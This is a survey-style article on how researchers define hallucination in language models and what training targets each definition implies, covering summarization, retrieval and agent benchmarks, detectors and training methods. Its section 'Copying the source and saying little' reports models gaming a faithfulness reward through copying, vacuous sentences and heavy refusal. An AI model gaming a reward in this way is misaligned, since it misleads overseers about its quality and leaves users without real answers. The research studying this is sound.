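# Competing definitions of hallucination in language models and the training targets they imply

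## What a definition of hallucination has to specify

A large language model is a program that learns from a vast body of text to predict the next word. It answers questions, summarizes documents and operates software by predicting one word after another. Researchers call its output hallucination when it has no proper basis. For example, the model may name the wrong winner of a prize, or include in a summary a profit that the article never mentioned. Researchers have worked for years to reduce hallucination without agreeing on what a proper basis is. The disagreement matters in practice because developers train models to avoid whatever they define as hallucination.

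*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with Sherlock Holmes. A user gives a model a passage which states that Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London, and asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. A researcher who works on summarization might well call this a hallucination, because they would check the reply against the passage, which it contradicts. A researcher who works on open-domain question answering, where a model answers from general knowledge without a document, might well disagree, because they would check the reply against the real world, where Holmes never had an address. A reader of Conan Doyle could also side with the passage, because it is correct within the stories.

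Liu and colleagues ask what it would then mean to report that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%". If a technique taught the model to repeat the address, the summarization researcher would see progress and the other researcher would see damage.

### How the word widened

Psychologists use "hallucination" for a perception that feels real but has no external cause. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), by Ziwei Ji and colleagues, explains that the term was borrowed because hallucinated text also seems real. It reads fluently and appears to be based on the material the model was given.

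According to Liu and colleagues, the term entered the field through machine translation. In 2019, Lee and colleagues used it for translations unrelated to the source sentence, which small changes to that sentence could trigger. In 2020, Maynez and colleagues applied it to summarization, where it covered any part of a summary that the document does not support, even if that part is true. Later work on summarization made it standard to distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. The 2022 survey's definition, content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", became standard, but authors soon broadened "source" to include databases and general knowledge.

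Researchers broadened the definition because people were asking chatbots questions with no document attached, so there was no source to be unfaithful to. In *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore list three kinds of hallucination: conflict with the user's input, conflict with what the model wrote earlier, and conflict with established facts. Their example of the third is a model that names the wrong mother for Afonso II of Portugal. They observe that recent research concentrates on factual errors, partly because these do more harm in applications.

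Later definitions also cover agents, which are language models that carry out a task over many steps by clicking, typing or running commands. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counts an agent's action as a hallucination when it is unfaithful to the task instructions, to the record of earlier steps, or to what the agent can currently observe. In one case, an agent has to message two colleagues, Mike Chen and Mark Johnson, about their passwords. It tries to switch from Mike's chat to Mark's, but the switch fails and the screen still shows Mike's chat. The agent carries on as if the switch had worked and sends Mike the password meant for Mark. This action is a hallucination because it rests on a belief that the screen contradicts. On this definition, an agent that picks the wrong button because it does not know the software has made a mistake but has not hallucinated. *LLM-based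 Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, a 2025 survey, uses a broader definition that includes "fictitious or erroneous operations" in anything from perception to communication.

Newer senses of hallucination have been added to the older ones. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines hallucination as unfaithful information that is not fully grounded or verifiable and that leads to actions at odds with observable facts. This definition combines grounding in a source, verifiability and an agent's conduct, but does not specify whether an answer must fail on all three or only one. *AI Hallucinations* (2024) tabulates more than fifty entries from different fields. Some require a confident tone, and one extends to a model that misreports its references.

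In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) examined the 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 40% counted any factual error as a hallucination, 35% only confident or plausible errors, 21% output unfaithful to a supplied document, and 4% output that contradicts itself. Their scheme has no category for an answer that ignores the request. Of the 24 first authors of such papers they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, and 4 reported having done so in their own work. An earlier audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, cited by Kim and colleagues, found that the share of papers offering any explicit definition had fallen steadily since 2021.

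People also disagree when they judge individual answers. *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), a competition to detect hallucinations in a shared set of examples, concluded that hallucination is a matter of degree and that different speakers set the threshold differently. The best programs that year did about as well as random guessing on the more ambiguous items. Weaknesses in the programs explain some of this failure, but no program can agree with all the human judges when they disagree with each other.

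### Reference, view and conflict policy

Liu and colleagues argue that the existing definitions share a structure but fill it in differently. The central part of this structure is the reference, which is whatever an evaluator checks an answer against. They write it as W = (S, H, R), where S is the set of possible states of the world, H is the set of possible histories of the interaction, such as instructions, dialogue and logs, and R is the set of rules that determine which states can go with which histories. A reference can be a single news article, a database, or the rules of chess together with a position on the board.

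The view, V(W, x), is the part of the reference available to the model when it processes an input x. The conflict policy, P, determines which source takes precedence when two disagree. For example, a supplied document may override what the model learned in training.

The evaluator then splits the answer y into claims, each of them one checkable statement, and calls the whole set C(y). A truth function T gives every claim c one of three labels: true, false or unknown. The definition follows:

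*y hallucinates if and only if C(y) contains at least one claim c for which T(x, c) = false.*

This definition classifies an answer as either hallucinated or not. An answer with one false claim among fifty counts as a hallucination, just as an entirely false answer does, so anyone who wants a rate has to decide separately whether to count answers or claims.

The Holmes reply contains the claims "Holmes has no real address" and "Holmes is fictional". Both are true if the reference is the real world. If the reference is only the passage, the first is false, and the second is unknown because the passage contains nothing about whether Holmes is fictional.

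Liu and colleagues work through four more cases. One involves retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers using documents fetched for the question. Another relies on parametric knowledge, which is what a model can state from training alone.

| Task | Reference | View | Conflict policy | A false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize an article on a company's earnings | The article | The whole article | The article overrides outside knowledge | The company beat expectations (the article reports a miss) |
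| Say who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature | Real-world facts | Nothing; the model uses parametric knowledge | The facts override the model's memory | Haruki Murakami won (Jon Fosse did) |
| Name the capital of Freedonia with the help of retrieved documents | The document collection and general knowledge | A page stating that Freedonia is fictional and has no capital | Retrieved documents override memory and the rest of the prompt | The capital is Freedstadt |
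| Click "Submit" on a payment page | The page's code | The page's code | The page overrides the instruction | A Submit button exists (the button reads "Confirm Payment") |

In the Nobel case, the view contains none of the reference, but the model's answer still counts as a hallucination under this definition. The view is useful for working out what went wrong and what might help. Retrieval enlarges the view, so it should help most where the reference consists of facts found in documents, and much less where the reference is the current state of a running program.

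*HalluWorld* (2026), by Liu, Gangal and colleagues, is the same group's benchmark based on this scheme. It tests models in small grid-shaped game worlds, chess positions and recorded command-line sessions, where software can work out the correct label for every question. The designers control each component, so they can change one while holding the others fixed. Some game levels contain notice-boards that contradict what the agent has observed, with the policy that observation takes precedence. In other comparisons, only the presentation of the scene changes. When a grid drawn in text characters replaced a structured list of objects, every model's accuracy on a set of spatial rotation questions fell to nearly zero, while accuracy on whether an object was present stayed close to perfect, a difference that a single hallucination rate would hide.

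The choices are harder outside such toy worlds. Liu and colleagues concede that open-domain questions have no complete reference, and they recommend using a bounded, dated one, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia. The label then shows only whether an answer agrees with that reference. They also concede that some conflicts between sources have no uniquely right policy, and ask only that evaluators state the policy they used. The Holmes example shows why stating it matters.

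The "unified" definition from Liu and colleagues also deliberately excludes some errors that others count as hallucinations. If an agent has an accurate picture of a web page but ignores its goal, Liu and colleagues call that a failure to follow instructions, not a hallucination. Zhang, Sun and colleagues count actions that violate the task instructions as hallucinations. Zhang, Li and colleagues do much the same for text, arguing that an answer that conflicts with the instruction usually reflects a misunderstanding of what the user wanted.

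### Claims that the reference leaves open

The label "unknown" creates a larger difficulty, because the formal definition counts only false claims as hallucinations. Liu and colleagues write that evaluators should not automatically treat a claim they cannot evaluate as a hallucination. In the Freedonia case, the model adds that the country has two million inhabitants. The retrieved page gives no population, so the claim is labeled unknown and does not affect the verdict. Yet researchers in the tradition of Maynez and colleagues aim to detect this kind of invention. They count anything a summary adds without support from the document as a hallucination, whether or not the document contradicts it.

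The rules in the earnings example can resolve the disagreement, because they state that the article is a "complete and authoritative description of the events". Read strictly, this means that anything the article does not report did not happen, which logicians call a closed-world assumption. Suppose the summary adds that the company's shares recovered the next morning. The article mentions no recovery, so under this assumption the claim changes from unknown to false, and the formal definition gives the same result as the summarization researcher's.

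Under this definition, a statement labeled "false" may be true. The shares may have recovered even if the article did not say so. A summary that explains where Southeast Asia is, for readers who need to know, is also labeled false if the article did not explain it. This is acceptable for evaluation as long as everyone remembers what the label means, but a model trained on such labels learns to leave out true and useful background along with invented claims.

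If we assume the source is complete, so that everything unreported did not happen, then a claim that adds an unreported event is false, but a claim that denies one is true. An article that never mentions layoffs would make "the company announced no layoffs" true, although nothing in the text supports the claim and a careful annotator would strike it out.

A cleaner fix is to keep all three labels and add a scoring rule that counts unknown claims as failures for this task. Zhang, Li and colleagues adopt such a rule for facts, treating all unverifiable content as hallucination to have a clear standard. They acknowledge the awkward result that a proposal for a new research paper counts as hallucination because nobody can verify it yet. The rule suits contract summaries much better than brainstorming.

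*HalluWorld* itself goes beyond the bare definition. Some of its questions can't be answered from the evidence the model has seen, so the correct response is "can't determine". Any definite answer fails, even a lucky guess that matches the hidden state of the world. Of the 529 questions in the command-line sessions, 107 target this kind of overclaiming. This is sensible to test, but it differs from testing for false claims about the world. A lucky guess is true, and it fails because the model had no grounds for it. The scheme can cover such questions only if the reference also includes a record of what the evidence settles.

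Liu and colleagues warn evaluators not to reduce "X is likely true" to "X is true" when they extract claims, and their framework covers the hedged version only if the model attaches a number to it. A definition therefore has to specify the reference, the view, the conflict policy, how to treat unknown claims, and whether it matters how firmly a claim is asserted.

### From a definition to a training target

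Developers train a language model in stages, some of which involve a definition of hallucination. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens, mostly from the web. Nobody labels claims at this scale, and Zhang, Li and colleagues point out that much of the text is fabricated or out of date. In supervised fine-tuning, which comes next, developers show the model prompts with good answers, and it learns to imitate them. Whoever writes or selects those answers has to decide what makes an answer good, and that decision implies a definition of hallucination.

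Developers can also train on comparisons. A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes answers with higher rewards more likely. The reward may come from human ratings, a second model trained to predict such ratings, or a program that checks the answer.

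The Holmes question can produce a preference pair of "221B Baker Street" and "Holmes is fictional and has no real address." An annotator who checks answers against the passage prefers the first, and one who checks them against the real world may prefer the second. The training data records which answer the annotator preferred but not which reference they used. Unless the prompt states which reference applies, the model has to infer a rule from many such preferences, and these conflict if annotators used different references.

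Human labels are expensive, so developers often use a detector, a program or model that labels answers or claims as hallucinated or not. They can use it to filter suspect answers out of the fine-tuning data, or use its output as the reward. In both cases the model is trained toward the definition the detector actually applies, which may differ from the one its designers intended. Kim and colleagues tested seven detectors that rely on signs of uncertainty, using two small open models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average hallucination score was highest, at 0.61, for questions that the model never answered correctly but on which it admitted uncertainty at least once. The average was 0.54 for confident errors that no rephrasing of the question corrected, and 0.43 for those that some rephrasing did correct. The detectors varied a good deal, so these differences are rough, but a developer who used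 such a score as a penalty could punish "I don't know" more heavily than a confident mistake.

This research uses four definitions of hallucination, each of which would label the training data differently. Context-unfaithfulness means making a claim that the supplied text contradicts or does not support. A factual error is a false claim about the real world. Unsupported confidence means stating a claim, true or false, more firmly than the model's own grounds justify. An intent failure means omitting, altering or inventing part of what the user asked for.

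## Hallucination as unfaithfulness to the supplied text

A claim is context-unfaithful if the supplied text contradicts it or leaves it open. The supplied text may be an article to summarize, a table to describe or a few passages that a search tool fetched, and nothing outside it counts as evidence.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues first stated this definition in full in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020). They applied it to spans, or runs of words, in a summary. Paraphrases of the article don't count as hallucinations, and neither does anything a reader can infer from it. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) gives an example of such an inference, in which a summary correctly mentions three fugitives although the number three appears nowhere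 in the article.

Maynez and colleagues divided hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which misrepresent material from the document, and extrinsic ones, which add material a reader could not infer from it. One of their test articles reports that Zac Goldsmith has won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and will probably face Labour's Sadiq Khan. One program's summary began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". This is intrinsic because it combines a person and an office from the article in a way the article does not support. Another program wrote "Nigel Goldsmith", which is extrinsic because the article mentions no Nigel. A third dated the election to 2016, which is correct but also extrinsic because the article does not give the year.

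Later researchers replaced this with the distinction from the previous section, between contradicting the source and adding claims it neither implies nor rules out. *SCOPE* (Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) uses this newer version. The error about Khan is intrinsic under the 2020 version but extrinsic under the newer one, because nothing in the article rules out that Khan had once been mayor. The newer version suits automatic checking, because a program only has to determine whether the source implies a claim, rules it out or does neither.

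In the 2020 study, three annotators checked each of 2,500 summaries, five for each of 500 BBC articles. Between 73% and 79% of the summaries from four now-obsolete programs contained a hallucination, mostly extrinsic. BBC journalists' own summaries also contained unsupported material in 76.9% of cases. In this dataset, called XSum, the "summary" is the sentence that introduces the article, and journalists often put information there that they do not repeat below, so a model that learns to imitate these sentences learns to add information that is not in the article it is given.

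### True details that the source lacks

The definition is hardest to accept when the added detail is true. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) gives the example of an article that refers only to "Mr Juncker" and a summary that calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The title and first name count as hallucinations because they are not in the article, even though both are correct and help the reader.

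To see how common this is, they labeled 2,838 entities (names, places, dates and numbers) in 800 XSum summaries by BART, a summarization model. The article supported 1,921 of them. Another 441 were unsupported but true, 421 were unsupported and either false or impossible to verify, and 55 misused something from the article. About half of the unsupported entities were true, whereas Maynez and colleagues had found that roughly nine in ten hallucinations were erroneous. Part of the gap arises because the annotators for Maynez and colleagues judged whole summaries, so one false detail made a summary false. The two studies also tested different models.

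Both teams thought that true additions could be acceptable. Dong, Wieting and Verga (2022), in *Faithful to the Document or to the World?*, linked the entities in summaries to an external knowledge base, which supplied a source for many of the true additions. In effect, this adds a database to the document as part of the reference.

Duong and colleagues defend the stricter rule with the example of a medical record. The record shows that a 45-year-old man with pneumonia received antibiotics, and a model writes in its summary that he received amoxicillin. They class this as unfaithful but factual, because amoxicillin is a common treatment for pneumonia. Even calling it factual is generous, because the record does not specify which antibiotic this patient received. Though amoxicillin is often the right guess, a doctor who relied on the summary could be misled.

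*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of answers based on supplied documents, also uses the strict rule. If an answer names a local police officer whom the source does not name, or adds that a restaurant takes credit cards, annotators mark a hallucination even if the detail may be true. The dataset uses this rule because models often get such details wrong, partly because their knowledge is out of date, and because developers of retrieval systems usually instruct them not to add facts of their own. Annotators also tag these spans "implicit_true" so that anyone with a more tolerant application can exclude them. *FaithBench* (2024), a dataset of summaries, adds the labels "questionable" and "benign" to "consistent" and "hallucinated" because people perceive hallucination differently.

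A developer who merges the "benign" label with "hallucinated", or ignores the "implicit_true" tag, will train a model to leave out Juncker's title.

### How researchers build the datasets

Niu and colleagues started with 2,965 inputs of three kinds: everyday questions with three retrieved passages each, Yelp records of restaurants and nightlife venues, and news articles. Six models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, responded to every input, giving 17,790 answers. Annotators with degrees in English, communications or related fields read each source alongside its six answers and marked every hallucinated span. For each span, they recorded whether it conflicted with the source or merely lacked a basis in it, and whether the problem was evident or subtle.

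Two people independently labeled each answer. They agreed 91.8% of the time on whether an answer contained a hallucination and 78.8% of the time on which spans were hallucinated. Answers on which they differed considerably received a third review. At least one hallucination appeared in 43.1% of the answers. The share was 68.6% for descriptions of businesses, where models often misread the structured data.

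In one example, a user asks how to prepare for an ultrasound. The retrieved passage recommends having a 3D scan between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and adds that the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. In the model's answer, the range for the best pictures becomes 20 to 32 weeks. An annotator can catch this error without knowing anything about ultrasound, and the label would stay correct even if the medical advice changed. The main practical advantage of context-unfaithfulness as a target is that all the evidence needed for the label is in the prompt. Annotators still need enough general knowledge to follow a news story, and the "implicit_true" tag requires a judgment about the world.

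Annotators also need an explicit rule for missing data. When the "WiFi" field in a Yelp record was blank, several models wrote "no WiFi". Under the closed-world assumption described earlier, that statement would be correct. Niu and colleagues decided that a blank means unknown, so their annotators marked these statements as hallucinations and gave them a separate tag.

Researchers still use this dataset. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests a detector on it and on parts of RAGBench, a collection of about 100,000 examples that includes questions about car manuals.

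### Entailment detectors

Human labeling is too slow to use on every answer, so researchers automate it with entailment. A text entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the text is. A typical detector splits the answer into claims. The sentence about the pneumonia patient becomes "the patient is 45", "the patient is male", "the patient has pneumonia" and "the patient received amoxicillin". A trained model then compares each claim with the source, or with sections of it if the source is long, and estimates the probability that the source entails the claim. If that probability falls below a threshold, often 0.5, the detector marks the claim as unsupported. It then combines the verdicts, for example by rejecting any answer with an unsupported claim.

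Splitting an answer into claims helps because a single score for the whole answer can hide one unsupported detail among several supported ones. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that a detector that checks claims separately caught more hallucinations than one that scores the whole text. The claim-by-claim detector also shows which part of the source each verdict is based on. The comparison did not include the strongest specialized checkers.

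One of those is MiniCheck-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. *HalluGuard* (2025) gives its results on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets with human labels. The measure is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of one class that a detector identifies correctly with the same share for the other class:

*balanced accuracy = ½ × (TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP))*

Here TP and TN are the correctly labeled positives and negatives, and FP and FN are the false positives and negatives. Random guessing scores 50%. MiniCheck-7B averaged 77.4%, with 84.0% on RAGTruth and only 59.2% on a set of questions written by experts.

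Even 84% accuracy leaves many false alarms. Suppose a detector is right 84% of the time on both supported and unsupported claims, and 10 of every 100 claims are unsupported. It will catch about 8 of those 10 but also flag about 14 of the 90 supported claims, so most of its warnings will be wrong. Niu and colleagues saw this pattern when they asked GPT-4 Turbo to find answers containing hallucinations. It caught 97.9% of them, but fewer than half of the answers it flagged contained one. Llama-2-13B, a much smaller model, did better overall after training on their labels. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hallucinations caught with the share of warnings that are right, was 78.7%, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4 Turbo.

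Harder examples widen the gap between detectors. *FaithBench* uses articles whose summaries existing detectors had disagreed about, and detectors were only about 50% accurate on them. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) later tested general-purpose models as judges on the same data. OpenAI's o3-mini had a balanced accuracy of 84.0%, while the small Llama-3.1-8B had 60.8%.

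An imperfect detector can still help when used to choose between answers. Niu and colleagues took two answers from weaker models for each of 450 test inputs. Picking one at random gave a hallucination in 52.4% of cases, and picking the one with fewer detected hallucination spans reduced this to 41.1%. When they accepted only answers with no detected spans, the rate fell to 19.3%, but 122 inputs were left with no answer.

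### Changing how the model chooses words

The first methods for making models more faithful to a document often did not retrain them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) proposed context-aware decoding in *Trusting Your Evidence*, which changes how a model picks each token. In their example, a model is asked how many World Cups Argentina has won. The supplied document lists wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but the model, trained mostly on older text, still answers "two".

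Their method runs the model twice at every step, once with the document and once without it. Each run gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, which the model normally converts into a probability. The method combines the two:

*new logit = (1 + α) × logit with the document − α × logit without the document*

The number α sets the strength of the correction, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding. Suppose the model gives "two" a probability of 0.5 and "three" 0.4 with the document, and 0.8 and 0.1 without it. With α = 1, each token's new weight is the square of its probability with the document divided by its probability without it, or about 0.31 for "two" and 1.6 for "three". "Three" is now about five times as likely as "two", because the document raised the probability of "three" and lowered that of "two".

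Shi and colleagues tested this on NQ-Swap, a set of questions whose documents contain a randomly substituted answer that the model is supposed to repeat. LLaMA-30B's accuracy rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. On news summaries, an automatic score for factual consistency rose from 76.8 to 87.8. These models are now outdated, but the formula shows that the definition implies the document should override the model's memory, even when the document is wrong.

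Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, tried a simpler correction that adds a bonus to the logit of every token that appears in the source. With Llama-2-13B on XSum, the same consistency score was 54.4 with a fixed bonus and 26.9 with context-aware decoding. On NQ-Swap, context-aware decoding did better, with 44.9% accuracy against 26.0% for the fixed bonus, probably because the bonus raises the logits of words in the source without lowering those of the answer the model remembers. A bonus for using the source's words also encourages copying, which is a serious problem when the bonus is part of a reward.

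### Training for faithfulness

When training is used to reduce hallucination, the result depends on how the reward treats true details that are missing from the source. Cao and colleagues used reinforcement learning on the XSum summaries with a reward that penalizes an entity only if a classifier judges it false. Entities missing from the source fell from 42.0% to 37.2% of all entities, while the share classed as unsupported but true rose from 21.4% to 24.0%. That rise could be partly an artifact, because the same classifier was used to measure it and to compute the reward. Two separate faithfulness measures also improved slightly. The model learned to leave out some false additions and keep the true ones, as the reward was designed to encourage.

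The SCOPE method of Duong and colleagues teaches the stricter rule without new human labels. They first fine-tune a model on half of a dataset. Then they generate a deliberately unfaithful answer for each input in the other half. The fine-tuned model, which sees the source, usually chooses the next token, but with probability α (a different quantity from the α above) the original model chooses it without seeing the source. The resulting text is fluent and mostly on topic, but it also reflects general patterns from pretraining. Each preference pair consists of the dataset's own answer, marked as better, and the unfaithful one.

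With too little corruption, the two answers are so similar that training lowers the probability of both, and the model starts to repeat itself. With too much, the bad answer is so easy to recognize that the model learns almost nothing. Values of α between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best.

SCOPE raised AlignScore, an entailment measure, from 56.3 to 65.1 with Llama-2-7B on XSum, and from 46.9 to 58.2 on summaries of medical papers. Human annotators compared 125 pairs of table descriptions and were told to count additions as faults even if they were true. They preferred SCOPE's description in 40.0% of pairs and the ordinary fine-tuned model's in 15.2%, and called the rest ties.

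The XSum result is surprising because the "better" answers in the training pairs are the journalists' introductions, most of which contain unsupported material by the 2020 definition. The pairs may still teach the model to be more faithful, as long as the corrupted answers are less faithful than the introductions. The model's overlap with the journalists' summaries, measured by ROUGE-L, also fell from 34.9 to 27.6. Duong and colleagues suggest that this reflects a departure from ordinary fine-tuning and less irrelevant text, but overlap alone cannot show whether the model also left out useful content.

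In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on synthetic questions. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had GPT-4o write a passage and a question around each. Some passages state the answer directly, some require several steps of reasoning, some include irrelevant material and some deliberately contradict the facts. The researchers know the correct answer to each of the 10,000 questions, so a simple program can check the model's answers.

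Si and colleagues trained with a variant of GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt, then makes those with rewards above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. When the researchers rewarded only correct short answers, the model began to copy fragments of the passage even when the task called for a full summary or explanation. GPT-4o's rating of its long answers fell from 64.3 before training to 23.5 after.

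To fix this, they asked the model for a long answer and a short one together. They then replaced the original passage with the long answer and asked the question again. The long answer earned a reward only if it led the model to the correct short answer. With this addition, the quality rating rose to 79.7. The share of XSum summaries in which MiniCheck found every statement supported rose from 64.2% to 74.4% for Llama-3-8B. However, a long answer can still earn full reward if it contains the right fact alongside several invented ones.

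A similar problem affects models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *GRACE* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by rewarding only its final answers. Its answers improved, but the average faithfulness of its reasoning steps to the supplied text fell from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for each faithful step improved both. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) also found that GRPO with outcome-only rewards made unfaithful reasoning behind correct answers worse, and used rewards for individual steps to counter it.

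### Copying the source and saying little

Maynez and colleagues warned in 2020 that entailment scores are easy to game, because a document always entails its own first sentence. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, show what happens when such a score becomes the reward. They trained models to answer questions from retrieved passages, with MiniCheck-7B as the checker and this common faithfulness reward:

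*R = number of supported sentences / number of sentences*

Copied sentences are nearly always supported. In the human labels of RAGTruth, 12.2% of the sentences that models had written themselves were unsupported, compared with 1.9% of those they had copied. If *s_a* is the share of a model's own sentences that are supported, *s_c* the same share for copied sentences and *ρ* the proportion of sentences it copies, then:

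*R = s_a + ρ (s_c − s_a)*

On those figures, the reward rises from 0.878 for a model that copies nothing to 0.981 for one that copies everything, even though the model has become no better at writing supported sentences of its own.

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward in several ways. The table shows the results on ASQA, a set of questions that call for long answers. A sentence is vacuous if the checker accepts it given only the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Exact match measures agreement with known correct answers.

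| Training | Reward | Exact match | Words per answer | Copied text | Refusals | Vacuous sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 45.5% | 73.5 | 38.8% | 6.1% | 21.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6% | 13.7 | 72.8% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| GRPO with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3 | 41.8% | 60.0 | 39.2% | 14.7% | 28.5% |
| GRPO with a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 20.2% | 36.9 | 11.8% | 64.5% | 67.4% |
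| Preference pairs ranked by the reward | 94.6 | 41.8% | 55.7 | 53.4% | 1.7% | 16.9% |

Plain GRPO earned a nearly perfect reward with short, largely copied answers that were correct much less often. With a penalty for drifting, the model copied about as much as it had originally, but refusals more than doubled. With a penalty for copying, it refused nearly two-thirds of the questions. Every version scored higher on faithfulness than the original model and lower on exact match.

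Their own method, Authored-Sentence Credit, gives a sentence credit only if it passes three tests. Fewer than half of its words may lie in verbatim matches of five words or more with the passages. The question alone must not be enough for the checker to accept it. And the checker must give a probability *p* above 0.5 that the passages support it. The credit then grows with the checker's confidence:

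*credit = 1 − ln p / ln 0.5*

A sentence at *p* = 0.5 earns nothing, one at 0.75 earns about 0.58, and one at 1 earns full credit.

Authored-Sentence Credit also ranks each sentence against all the others sampled for the same question, so copied, vacuous or unsupported sentences always come last. GRPO compares whole answers, so a copied sentence in a high-scoring answer becomes more likely along with the rest of the answer. Of the sentences whose probability GRPO would have changed in samples from the untrained models, it would have reinforced 72.0% of the copied ones and 75.5% of the non-vacuous ones that the models wrote themselves and the passages supported.

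Pham and colleagues trained four models of up to nine billion parameters and tested each on five datasets. In the median case, the error rate among sentences the models wrote themselves fell by 38%, and the number of supported sentences of this kind rose by 46%. Both figures come from checkers not used in training. Human annotators also found a smaller share of unsupported sentences on 250 questions, down from 33.2% to 24.8%. The tests for copying and vacuity were both necessary. Without the copying test, Qwen3.5-9B copied more than it originally had, and without the vacuity test, its error rate on a set of expert questions doubled.

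The method's copy test only matches strings of words, so it counts a close paraphrase as the model's own writing. The method also gives no credit for refusing, so the trained models refuse less often than the originals, even when the passages do not contain the answer. In those cases, the model that Pham and colleagues used as a judge preferred the original model's refusal.

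## Hallucination as factual error

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji et al., 2025) gives the example of a document which states that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. If a user asks where the Games took place according to the document, and a model answers "Paris", the answer is true but unfaithful to the text. A factual error, by contrast, is a false claim about the real world, whatever any supplied text says. This definition matters most when there is no supplied text, as when someone asks a chatbot for a biography. The evaluator then has to find something else to check the answer against, and researchers have made very different choices.

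### Three references for a fact

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) judge claims against the real world. A claim counts as true only if it is literally true, so "Libras have friendly personalities" is false even if astrologers believe it. In practice they rely on public evidence, and they compare their standard with that of a scientific article or Wikipedia.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, ask only whether a fixed source that readers trust supports the claim, and they chose English Wikipedia as that source. Other people can reproduce these labels, but a true claim can still be marked as unsupported. In one of their examples, a model wrote that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated money to charities. The annotators marked the claim as unsupported because his Wikipedia page mentions no donations, although he may well have made some.

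Bang and colleagues reserve the word "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the training data or the user's input. They treat factual errors as a separate problem, partly because the two need different fixes. A model that makes things up should be trained to abstain when it lacks the relevant information, while a model with outdated knowledge needs newer information, for example from retrieval.

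The table applies each reference to three answers that a model might give in late 2024, if its training data ended in September 2023.

| Answer | Real world | Wikipedia as of September 2023 | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo | False (Paris hosted them in 2024) | Supported | Consistent |
| Smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck | False | Unsupported, except as a superstition | Consistent, because people often repeat it |
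| The Hong Kong bookstore Storyhouse has a unique collection of novels | False (no such shop exists) | Unsupported | Inconsistent |

Bang and colleagues do not count the Tokyo answer as a hallucination. Under their rule, a claim is acceptable if some part of the training data supports it, so the mirror answer would not count either. A developer who adopted this rule as a training target would have no reason to remove popular superstitions. A developer who judged answers against the real world would want to correct both, perhaps by adding fine-tuning examples that give Paris as the host. But Bang and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a model on new facts can encourage hallucination.

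The training data is also very hard to use as a reference, because nobody can easily check whether any of its trillions of tokens supports a claim. In *HalluLens*, Bang and colleagues therefore generate questions from Wikipedia pages, assuming that most advanced models have learned from them. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts these questions and calls the assumption a documented approximation. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, object that a model may have learned a claim elsewhere, so an answer that contradicts Wikipedia does not necessarily contradict the training data. For these questions, *HalluLens* in effect checks answers against a fixed source.

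Bang and colleagues' questions about invented things come closer to testing models against the intended reference, their training data. The researchers made up names such as *Penapis lusitanica* by mixing words from the names of real species, and had other models invent shops and products. No training text describes these things, so a model that describes one is making the description up. Among the 13 models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, Mistral-7B treated the invented thing as real in 86% of cases and Llama-3.1-405B in 7%.

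### Short questions with one answer

*TruthfulQA* targets falsehoods that people repeat. Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people would get wrong, because a model that learns to imitate human text can also learn human mistakes. When they asked GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version predicted seven years of bad luck, while the smallest replied only "You smash a mirror." Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones from the same family. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

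The smallest model's reply passed because Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false. "No comment" also passes, so a model could score 100% without answering any questions, and so they also judged whether answers were informative. The best model was both truthful and informative 21% of the time, compared with 87% for the person.

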